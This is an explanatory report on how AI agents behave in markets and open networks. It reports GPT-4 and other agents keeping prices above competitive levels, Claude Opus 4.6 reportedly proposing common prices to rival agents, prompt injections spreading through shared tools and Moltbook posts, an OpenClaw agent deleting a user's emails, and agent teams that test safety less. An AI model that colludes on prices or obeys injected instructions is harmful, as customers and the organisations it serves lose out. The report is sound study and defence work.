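*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was an early demonstration that language models can collude on prices. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the rival was software.

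Prices consistently settled above the competitive level. When the prompt repeated that profit was the priority, the two sellers together made almost as much as a monopolist would. When it mentioned that lower prices sell more, they charged less.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war was part of the cause. When they returned to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent raised its price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount.

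Better models still set prices above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

Differences between sellers can weaken the effect. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this mainly with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

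| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants quick profits | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

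Having five sellers helped customers a great deal, but using models of different sizes didn't, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one. Other differences between agents may also protect customers less when the models are more capable. With GPT-5-mini, prices were still 42% above the competitive level when one agent had less data, and 36% above it when one prioritised quick profits.

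In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied a market where prices are harder to keep high. The products were identical and the cheapest seller got every sale, so older pricing algorithms usually ended up charging close to cost. Agents that chose a price every round after seeing the full price history still kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a mix of prices to use over the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. An inspector who read only the prompt and tested only the underlying model could miss this difference.

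Agents that can exchange messages may coordinate prices more directly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business and later wrote that its "pricing coordination worked".

### Why a company has little reason to stop it

Keppo and colleagues found that telling the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices. With two patient agents, the average price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, which was close to cost.

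That would be very good for customers, but the sellers would make almost no profit. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may not want to give their pricing agents such an instruction, and that regulators may be unable to check whether they do.

The company may not know there is a problem, because it gave the agent an ordinary instruction to maximise profit and then saw its profit rise. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no. A careful merchant could accept that answer and still end up overcharging.

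A company has some reason to undercut its rivals. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the undercutting prompt with one that didn't, the undercutting agent earned more. But both still charged more than competitive sellers would, so this incentive doesn't necessarily restore competition.

Legal risk gives companies another reason to act. Fish and colleagues report that an official at the US Department of Justice warned in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". This risk is a stronger deterrent when agents have exchanged messages about prices than when they have only watched each other's prices.

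### From simulated markets to real ones

Project Deal involved real goods, but the traders were colleagues at an AI company who had volunteered and received $100 each. Suppliers who deal with strangers have more to gain from manipulation. The other bargaining experiments were simulations, with fixed rules and no manager to step in when an agent did something strange.

The pricing experiments leave out even more. A real roaster's costs change, new competitors arrive, and customers may switch to tea. These changes could make high prices harder to maintain, but also harder for customers to recognise.

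Some evidence comes from real markets, but it is mostly about older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits the idea that the algorithms stopped competing. Keppo and colleagues say there is little public data on pricing by language models because companies have only recently started using them for this.

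The simulations are therefore good evidence that agents can keep prices high without an agreement, and useful evidence about which designs make this more likely. They don't show how often this happens in real markets or how much it costs customers, so the 22% in Keppo and colleagues' experiment is not a forecast for coffee.

### Who can prevent each failure

| Failure | The principal | The marketplace | The competition authority |
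|---|---|---|---|
| An agent bargains badly | Tests the agent and approves the deal before it commits | Allows time to cancel | Has little role |
| An agent takes the first offer | Requires several quotes | Collects offers and shows them together | Has little role |
| Agents ignore other users' requests | Gives clear instructions about compromises | Blocks commitment until the agent has read its messages | Has little role |
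| Sellers' agents discuss prices | Can report suspicious offers | Bans such messages, monitors them and suspends offenders | Investigates and prosecutes |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high without messages | Looks for sellers elsewhere | Compares all sellers' prices and limits the data they share | Restricts data sharing and examines mergers |

Requiring people's approval before their agents committed to a deal would probably have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. It wouldn't necessarily have helped the people represented by Haiku, who thought their deals were fair. Tom's approval screen should therefore show him the offers his agent rejected and, if possible, what others recently paid for the same machines. Even this won't help if every supplier charges too much, because $19,900 will look normal.

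*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes proposals to give everyone a decent basic agent, or to use credentials to match agents of similar ability. A basic agent would at least protect people from the worst deals. Matching would be harder, because Liang and Xu's results suggest that two equally capable models can still divide the gains very unevenly. A large supplier with an excellent agent would also have little reason to deal only with agents as good as its own.

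A marketplace can more easily deal with the race to reply first. For example, it could collect offers for ten minutes and show them all at once in random order. The stronger models that Bansal and colleagues tested had little preference for a business's position in search results, so this might work well, though the researchers didn't test it.

High prices are harder to police. The marketplace can see all the sellers' prices, which no single customer can, and it could check whether prices stay high when costs fall. But two sellers that quickly match each other's prices may be competing fiercely or avoiding competition, and the prices alone may not show which.

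The marketplace could also make sellers keep their prices fixed for a while. If the two roasters could change prices only every four weeks, one that cut its price would gain $70 a week for four weeks before its rival could respond. Staying at $15 would then be more profitable only if δ were at least about 0.87. But most companies value a dollar next week at almost a full dollar, so a patient pricing agent would still stay at $15. The rule would also stop sellers from passing on lower costs quickly.

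Limiting what sellers know about each other may help more. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, prices fell a long way when one agent had less data. The marketplace can stop sharing private sales figures, but it can't easily hide prices that customers need to see. Hiding prices wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Bichler and colleagues found that an agent could still learn to charge slightly less than a high-priced rival without seeing the rival's prices, which kept both agents' prices above cost.

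A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also earns more from a $15 bag than from a $12 one, as long as customers keep buying. So its own rules may not be enough, particularly if customers have nowhere else to buy.

Competition authorities don't have this conflict of interest, and they can act across several marketplaces. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, which sells software for setting rents, targeted the use of competitors' non-public data. Authorities could also look more closely at mergers that would reduce the number of sellers from five to three. When agents have neither exchanged messages nor shared private data, authorities may have no agreement to prosecute. They could still ask companies to keep a working copy of each pricing agent, with the same prompt, data and update schedule, and test how it responds when a simulated rival cuts its price.

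## Dealing with unknown agents on open networks

A marketplace can suspend a seller that cheats, and companies with a contract can take each other to court. Agents that meet on the open internet may have neither protection. Suppose one of Tom's espresso machines needs a pump that the manufacturer no longer makes, and none of his usual suppliers has one. His agent searches the web and gets a reply from another agent, which claims to represent a parts dealer and offers to ship a pump today for $600, paid in advance. Nobody Tom knows has heard of this dealer.

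Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown agent as potentially hostile, even if it seems cooperative. Tom could keep his agent away from unknown agents, let it deal with them under tight limits, or rely on public services that help unfamiliar agents check each other.

### The cost of each option

Staying out is the safest option, and many companies lose very little by it. But Tom might have to replace a $5,000 machine because he can't get a $600 part.

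A tightly limited agent could collect quotes from strangers without being able to pay them or see customer data. Reid and colleagues suggest giving such an agent few tools, a written procedure to follow, and fixed formats for the messages it passes on, so that ordinary software can check them. They also recommend tests in which testers play a hostile counterparty, and containment testing, in which testers play the agent's own model and try to break out of its restrictions. Containment testing is especially useful because it shows how much damage the agent could do after an attacker had taken control of it. A tightly limited agent does less, however, and someone at the café chain has to complete the purchase.

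The third option gives the agent more freedom. The agent finds other agents through public registries and checks them using outside identity and reputation services. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because several independent authorities share the work and none is in charge. Tom would then depend on services he doesn't control, which attackers can also target. Reid and colleagues describe most of this infrastructure as immature, and would still cap what an agent can spend and how fast it can act.

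Agents aren't good at judging strangers for themselves, although letting them do so would be simpler. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which the agents playing deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another experiment they cite, one persuasive hostile agent reduced a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

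Checking everything also has drawbacks. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents working in teams could spend resources to verify what a teammate told them. The agent that never learned to trust its teammates lost every scenario in which something went wrong, and 99% of its failures came from a penalty for indecision. Those agents met the same partners repeatedly, so the result is weak evidence about a dealer Tom will use once. Still, it suggests that checks should depend on what is at stake.

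For the pump, Tom should choose the second option. His agent can find the dealer, and he can pay with a card that lets him dispute the charge.

### What each way of establishing trust assumes

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six ways for agents to establish trust. Here is how they would apply to the parts dealer:

| Mechanism | What Tom's agent would rely on | What has to be true | How it can fail |
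|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The dealer's description of itself | The dealer is honest | Anyone can write a false description |
| Brief (a credential) | A signed statement from an outside body | That body checks carefully and withdraws bad credentials | The body is careless, or the credential is out of date |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier buyers | The buyers are real, separate and honest | The dealer invents buyers, or behaves well until a large order |
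| Stake | A deposit the dealer loses if it cheats | Someone can establish who was at fault | Cheating earns more than the deposit |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did | The task is precise enough to check | The program correctly does the wrong thing |
| Constraint | Limits on what either agent can do | The limits have no gaps | An attacker finds a gap, or the agent can't do its job |

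A registry is a directory where agents can look up some of this information. Being listed means little unless the registry checks its entries.

Credentials can mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without any checking. It cites research by Edelman, who found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Dishonest websites have more to gain from a seal, so they are especially likely to get one if the certifier doesn't check.

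A deposit doesn't require Tom to believe anything about the dealer's character. Suppose the dealer could keep his $600 without sending the pump, and would then lose a deposit of D dollars with probability p. Cheating loses money on average if

p × D > 600.

If an arbitrator would correctly blame the dealer 60% of the time, the deposit must exceed $1,000. But the dealer could take $600 from each of 20 buyers on the same day and lose only one deposit. The deposit therefore has to cover all the dealer's open orders, which would be expensive for a small honest dealer. Hu and Rong warn that large deposits favour wealthy participants and don't deter an attacker willing to lose the money.

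Cryptographic proofs work best for digital tasks. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data, and secure hardware can confirm which program ran. Neither can confirm what was physically delivered, such as whether a box contains a pump.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough, and propose four tiers. For reading public information (T0), self-descriptions and any available credentials will do. Small, reversible payments (T1) need signed requests, receipts and perhaps a small deposit. For high-stakes actions (T2), they recommend proofs and a deposit that covers the worst-case loss. Life-critical tasks (T3) need all of this and human approval. Hu and Rong compared designs but ran no experiments. Tom's card payment to the dealer fits T1, but sending the same $600 in cryptocurrency would be much harder to justify.

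### What developers have built since

Developers have begun to combine these mechanisms. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for three public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared database that no single company runs. The registries hold agents' identities, feedback, and the results of independent checks, respectively. The standard extends A2A and allows the checks to vary with the risk of the task, from ordering a pizza to diagnosing a disease.

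A developer's post in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum describes a deposit system called AgentChain. An agent that accepts a computing task locks up a deposit and returns its answer. Anyone can dispute the answer within a set period by putting up a deposit of their own. The software then narrows the disagreement by a factor of eight in each round, so eleven rounds are enough to isolate a single step in a calculation with 4 billion steps. The system checks that step, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit.

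This method avoids repeating a huge calculation, but it works only when there is a calculation to repeat. If the dealer says it posted the pump and Tom says it never arrived, there is no single step to check.

Researchers have also proposed more complete systems. *InterSAGE* (2026) would add identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability to existing protocols such as A2A and MCP. Project NANDA at MIT is assembling a registry run by many institutions, with records of agents' accuracy, timeliness and incidents. But Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that no reputation system in use could reliably resist fake identities. They also want safeguards against language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when summarising feedback.

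### How one seller can invent its own customers

Suppose the parts dealer has cheated three buyers, and each gave it one star out of five. It registers 47 new agents, which each report a successful purchase and give it five stars. Its average is now

(3 × 1 + 47 × 5) / 50 = 4.76.

Tom's agent finds a dealer with 50 customer reviews. The dealer wrote the 47 good ones itself under different identities, and its three real customers left bad ones. This is a Sybil attack, in which one operator pretends to be many. It works because the reputation system treats the number of reviewers as evidence, and creating a reviewer is free. The dealer could also escape the bad reviews by starting again under a new identity. Treating newcomers with suspicion makes starting again less attractive, but it also penalises honest new businesses.

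A single score hides other weaknesses. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting several dimensions of trust separately. For example, Tom might care whether the dealer settles disputes, even if it answers messages quickly. Separate scores are more informative when the ratings are honest, but the 47 fake buyers can falsify those ratings too.

Moltbook showed how easily one operator can acquire many identities. This Reddit-style forum for AI agents opened on 28 January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a key in the website's code that gave them access to its whole database. The agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how quickly people could register agents, and had no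 way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script.

An owner with 88 agents could have each one endorse all the others, producing 88 × 87 = 7,656 endorsements. There may have been fewer than 17,000 people, since one person could have opened several accounts. Many of the agents may also have been inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 active agents in more than 4 million posts.

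Some operators coordinated their agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found an identical command for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 agent names. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had written about 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

Anyone who found the exposed database could also have taken over an established agent instead of creating a fake one, because the database contained the login keys of every agent, including those with high reputation scores. Moltbook's team fixed the problem within hours of Wiz's report. These findings show how easy it can be to create fake identities, but because the forum had much less at stake than a market for goods, they don't show how often sellers use fake identities to defraud buyers.

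### Binding agents to a person or company

One remedy is to link every agent to a principal. If the reputation system has a record that the dealer owns the 47 five-star reviewers, it can exclude their ratings, and the average falls back to one star.

Chan and colleagues compare this to number plates, which connect a car to its owner without displaying the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private until it is needed, as Ruth's operator could, but it would hold a valuable list of agents and their owners. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. On Moltbook, linking agents to owners did not stop owners from creating huge numbers of agents, and the flaw exposed about 35,000 email addresses.

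Binding also depends on how well the principal is checked. If the dealer can register 47 companies cheaply, each fake buyer can be bound to a different company.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all. An investigator puts distinctive wording, called a canary, into text that the agent will read. The company that supplies the agent's model then searches its records for the canary to find the account responsible. More robust canaries can survive paraphrasing. The method exposes far fewer people than a universal register, but it depends on the model company's cooperation, and there may be no such company if the agent runs on its owner's computer.

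### One credential per person

A stricter remedy, proof of personhood, gives each person only one main credential. Tom could still run ten agents, but together they would count as one reviewer.

The hard part is showing that nobody has two credentials. Reid and colleagues note that existing methods often rely on government documents, phone numbers or bank cards, and are difficult to scale. They also exclude people who lack these things. If a scheme covered 99% of adults in a country with 50 million of them, it would leave out 500,000 people, who are probably less likely to have other options. (These figures are illustrative.)

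People could also rent out their credentials. At $5 each, the dealer's 47 reviewers would cost $235, a small expense for a fraud worth $12,000.

Privacy is easier to protect. A credential can show that a real person is responsible without revealing who, and its holder can use a different pseudonym on each service, just as Ruth's agent could use different keys. But then a seller with a terrible reputation on one service could start afresh on another. Making bad sellers' reputations carry over to every service means giving up some privacy, at least for sellers.

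### Looking for suspicious behaviour

Behavioural detection doesn't require anyone to present credentials. Li used the timing of posts on Moltbook to estimate whether people were prompting the agents that posted there. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting could mean a person had intervened. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

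Suppose two agents each post every four hours on average. If the gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the coefficient is about 0.2. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, it is about 1.3. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced:

| Classification | Share of agents Li could classify |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 54.8% |

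Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted often enough to include. Agents with irregular timing were the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown, which supports the method. However, the classification had no significant association with promotional language or with the characteristics of owners' accounts. Someone who knows about the test could also evade it by scheduling their posts.

Timing also can't show whether two agents share an owner. *Agents in the Wild* looked for shared ownership by comparing agents' posts, active hours and names, and by checking whether agents replied to themselves. It found 301 groups of agents with matching name patterns. These signals can catch careless operators, but a language model can easily give 47 fake buyers different names and writing styles. Two honest cafés that use the same purchasing agent might look more alike than the dealer's fakes.

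These remedies suit different problems. Detection is useful for cleaning up a forum, where a mistaken warning does little harm. Proof of personhood makes most sense when each person should have one vote. For a purchase, binding the seller to a company is usually enough, because Tom needs to know whom to pursue if the pump never arrives, not whether the dealer is a unique human being.

### How planted instructions spread through shared tools

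Even if the dealer is honest, a tool that Tom's agent uses to check the price can cause a problem. Agents often use tools such as currency converters and translation services from public registries, and thousands of organisations may depend on the same tool.

Reid and colleagues describe how an attack could spread. Someone takes over a popular tool, which continues to return correct data but adds a prompt injection. Some agents follow it directly. Others pass it on in their own messages, as the roaster's agent did after reading the grower's invoice. Within hours, the same instruction could be influencing agents in dozens of organisations that have never dealt with each other. Even a company that vets its own agents carefully can be affected.

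Fortune (2026) reported that 14 fake "skills" appeared within days on ClawHub, a site that supplies add-ons for OpenClaw agents. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected users' computers, and one reached the site's front page.

Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research institute Simula looked for prompt injections in 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook's first 72 hours. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506, or about one for every 45 items. A single actor was responsible for 61% of the injections that targeted software interfaces. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says people had instructed the most manipulative agents to behave that way.

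*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a later analysis, put the rate at about 10% in a larger collection from Moltbook. The two figures may not use the same definition, so they don't show that attacks became more common. They also count attempts, which have no effect if the agents that read them ignore them.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Among new MCP servers, the programs that supply these tools, the share with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Tools that can change things, for example by editing files or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever ran the tool.

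A tool written with AI may be as safe as any other, and a person may have checked it thoroughly. But if AI lets developers publish tools much faster, registries will need more reviewers or better automatic checks. A malicious tool that can send money does more harm than one that can only read a web page.

Publishers can sign their tools, but as with agent cards, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. Tom's company should therefore allow only versions it has tested, and treat whatever a tool returns as information, never as an instruction. It will also have to test updates promptly, because old versions may have security flaws.

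Registries can remove a bad tool, but copies may remain elsewhere. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can stop an attack that crosses several registries. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted thousands of honest businesses by shutting down a shared service.

### Who should run the infrastructure

The case for governments is that they can make registration compulsory and already keep registers of companies. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), from a researcher at China's internet registry CNNIC, describes one possible central system, in which an "Agent Root" approves registries, the registries list agents, and a third layer helps other agents find them. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches per second.

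Speed therefore isn't a serious obstacle. Control of the root is a bigger one, because whoever has it decides which registries count. A government could use the root to track its critics' agents or exclude them, and other countries might refuse to recognise it. Criminals could also keep running unregistered agents, though businesses could refuse to deal with those agents.

Private companies can move faster. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). In MediaPost's *Meta Moltbook Acquisition Teases Fully Automated Future*, Meta's Vishal Shah describes Moltbook as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Less than six weeks earlier, Wiz had found that Moltbook couldn't distinguish agents from people. Meta may fix this, but Shah's description overstated how well Moltbook verified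 agents.

Chan and colleagues expect platforms to be crucial in spreading identity checks, because customers may prefer services where someone is accountable. But Reid and colleagues note that a company has little reason to issue identities to agents it doesn't control. A platform could also favour its own agents in search results.

An industry body could avoid some of these conflicts. Reid and colleagues compare what is missing to Let's Encrypt, a free service that made secure web connections almost universal. But Let's Encrypt only has to check that someone controls a website, which it does automatically, whereas an agent registry may have to establish who is legally responsible, which costs money.

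Supporters of decentralised networks object to any central provider. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) argues that relying on one assumes there is a party everyone trusts, which an open network lacks. It proposes records that participants can recompute for themselves. This protects against a corrupt operator, but Hu and Rong warn that blockchains add cost and delay, can expose private information, and remain vulnerable to fake reviewers. Tom would also have nobody to call if the network wrongly listed his agent as a fraud.

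Splitting the work among these groups would be better than giving it all to one. Governments could confirm which company or person is responsible for an agent, as they already do for businesses. Several competing registries could help agents find each other, and a decentralised log could make it harder for any registry to alter its records secretly. An industry body could coordinate the removal of malicious tools. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise shared identity services, but none has taken this on.

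The power to cut an agent off is the hardest to assign. A registry that can do it alone could close an honest business overnight by mistake, but if several registries have to agree first, a compromised tool keeps spreading while they decide. A temporary suspension with a quick appeal would limit both kinds of harm, but somebody would have to hear the appeals, including those from owners in countries that don't recognise the registry's authority.

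## What people review, approve and stop at each stage

Many of the controls described so far end with a person. A supervisor approves refunds over $200, Tom approves an order, and Ruth confirms her new account number on her phone. These controls work only if that person has time to look, can understand what they see, and has the power to refuse.

### How the job changes from stage to stage

| Stage | What people mainly do | When they do it | What happens if nobody looks |
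|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | Check finished work, or a sample of it | After the agent acts | The organisation finds and corrects mistakes later |
| Representing a person or company to outsiders | Approve commitments | Before the agent commits | The agent waits |
| Between organisations under shared rules | Investigate warnings and cancel bad deals | During the clearance period | The deal becomes binding |
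| On open networks | Set limits, and decide whether to restart an agent that reaches one | Before the agent starts and after it stops | The limit caps the loss |

Inside one organisation, Maria can read her agent's report on overdue invoices before anyone relies on it, and she doesn't have to approve each of the 300 invoices the agents open. Reviewing finished work is harder when several agents contributed to it, because the plan may be in one agent's log and the mistake in another's. Reid and colleagues suggest periodically asking reviewers to reconstruct how the agents completed a task, then measuring how long the reviewers take and which hand-overs they miss.

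When an agent represents someone to outsiders, the review has to come before the agent commits to a deal. Tom can't take back an order by reading the transcript afterwards, so his agent should stop for his approval just before it accepts. He doesn't need to approve every message in the negotiation.

Between organisations, a clearance period gives people time to cancel a deal, but some problems don't show up in any single deal. Suppose one insurer on a comparison site cuts its price slightly, and thousands of customers' agents switch to it within minutes. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents move to the next-cheapest insurer, which does the same. Every agent is following its instructions and every customer's log looks normal, so only someone who can see the whole market would notice the pattern. Reid and colleagues recommend shared monitoring that can slow or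 pause trading, as stock exchanges do, and compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market.

On an open network, nobody runs a clearance period or can pause the market. The deploying organisation therefore has to set limits in advance on its own agent, such as its actions per minute, its total spending and how often it uses each tool. When the agent reaches a limit, software stops it, and a person decides whether to let it continue. Reid and colleagues warn that these limits are hard to choose. A low limit stops the agent on an ordinary busy day, while a high one allows a large loss.

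Later stages also need the earlier kinds of review. Tom's agent should have a spending cap when it contacts an unknown parts dealer, but someone should still approve the pump purchase.

### Why speed and irreversibility defeat human review

Suppose a faulty agent sends 30 payments of $20 a minute, all to the wrong people. If someone needs three minutes to notice and stop it, the agent sends 90 payments, worth $1,800. More generally, the expected loss is

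r × t × v × (1 − u),

where r is the number of harmful actions per minute, t is the number of minutes it takes to stop the agent, v is the cost of each action, and u is the share of that cost that the organisation can recover.

A slow response does little harm if the agent is editing order records that the company can restore. It also matters less if the agent acts once an hour, because a person has time to step in after the first mistake. Human review fails first when the agent acts quickly and its actions are hard to undo, as with rapid payments to strangers. An automatic limit of $100 in total would stop the agent after five $20 payments, even if nobody was monitoring it.

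This can also happen inside an organisation or on a personal account. Reid and colleagues mention that Meta's alignment director watched an OpenClaw agent delete all her emails. Seeing what an agent is doing isn't much use without a way to stop it quickly, so reviewers need the authority and tools to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access and cancel actions that haven't yet taken effect.

A company could avoid such losses by requiring a person to approve every action beforehand, but then it would need enough people.

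### How many reviewers a company needs

If a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 100 hours a day. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, the company needs about 17 reviewers.

With only one reviewer, 1,880 actions would still be waiting at the end of the first day. If the reviewer tried to clear them all, each would get about 11 seconds. Every action would be recorded as approved by a person, but hardly any would have been properly reviewed.

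Reviewing only the most consequential 5% of actions means reviewing 100 a day, which takes five hours. One person can do that and still have an hour to check 20 of the other 1,900 actions, chosen at random. This sample is useful because the rules used to select the 5% can be wrong. If the rules pick up 90% of the consequential mistakes and the reviewer recognises 70% of those, only 63% (0.9 × 0.7) of the consequential mistakes are caught. A more careful reviewer still can't catch the ones that the rules miss.

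Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. Without one, a company can double the number of agents and leave the same person to approve everything they do. If the queue exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. The World Economic Forum also suggests rotating approvers and setting time limits for passing a case to someone else.

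### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data on what people approve comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve them without reading them.

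In a study that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect, but the vendor recorded the answer. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down people's attention.

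The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer that it compared with the testers. In a blog post about the results, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't keep people safe, but asks for more independent evidence on the automatic alternative.

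Many users avoid permission requests. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set it to allow any shell command. Another 43% had rules that in practice allowed almost as much, for example by letting the agent run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. This could be a sensible use of their attention, but it works only for mistakes they can spot and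 stop in time. The figures don't show how many mistakes they missed.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the gap still suggests that they read plans. This supports asking Tom to approve one complete order instead of 40 small steps.

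### Testing whether the review is real

A company can test its reviewers with a seeded-error test, which adds deliberate mistakes to their normal work. For the shop's refund agent, these could include a refund to the wrong customer, a duplicate payment, and a $900 refund for a $90 item. The payment system must block these test transactions even if a reviewer approves them, just as approving the dangerous command did nothing in Anthropic's study.

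If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, their detection rate is 70%. With 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 81%, so the company can't tell whether its reviewers miss a fifth of the errors or more than two-fifths. If they caught 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. A small company could accumulate 200 seeded errors over several months, provided the work and the reviewers' workload stay similar.

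The result also depends on the errors chosen. Reviewers who notice a $900 refund for a $90 item may miss a refund that breaks an obscure rule about sale items. Reid and colleagues suggest also using real cases from the past. The company first gives people plenty of time to work out the right answers, then checks how many mistakes reviewers catch at their normal workload. If reviewers catch 90% with plenty of time but 50% on a normal day, reducing their caseload would help more than further training.

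Two simpler measures can reveal a problem sooner. The first is review time. If a careful review takes three minutes and the median approval takes six seconds, most reviews aren't careful. But a slow approval doesn't prove that the review was careful, because the reviewer may have been away from their desk.

The second is the reversal rate, the share of the agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. Suppose an audit finds that 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, but reviewers reverse only 0.2%. Even if every reversal was correct, they missed nine in ten mistakes. Without the audit, managers couldn't tell whether the low rate meant that reviewers were missing mistakes or that the agent rarely made them. Managers shouldn't set a target for reversals, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless actions.

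The company should decide beforehand what it will do if reviewers fail. It could give them fewer cases, show them better information, or replace the approval with a strict limit in software. The World Economic Forum recommends regular practice on cases with known answers, and Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they keep the skills to judge the agent's work.

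### When agents are supposed to check each other

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents catches its own mistakes, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, a single agent or a team had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

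The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A more capable model didn't guarantee a safer team. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6, about 36 with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

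Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to analyse the agents' transcripts. They found that the teams tested the complete software less often than single agents did, discovered fewer harmful results, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Each programmer had a narrow assignment, and often nobody took responsibility for the whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in human bystanders since the 1960s.

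Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

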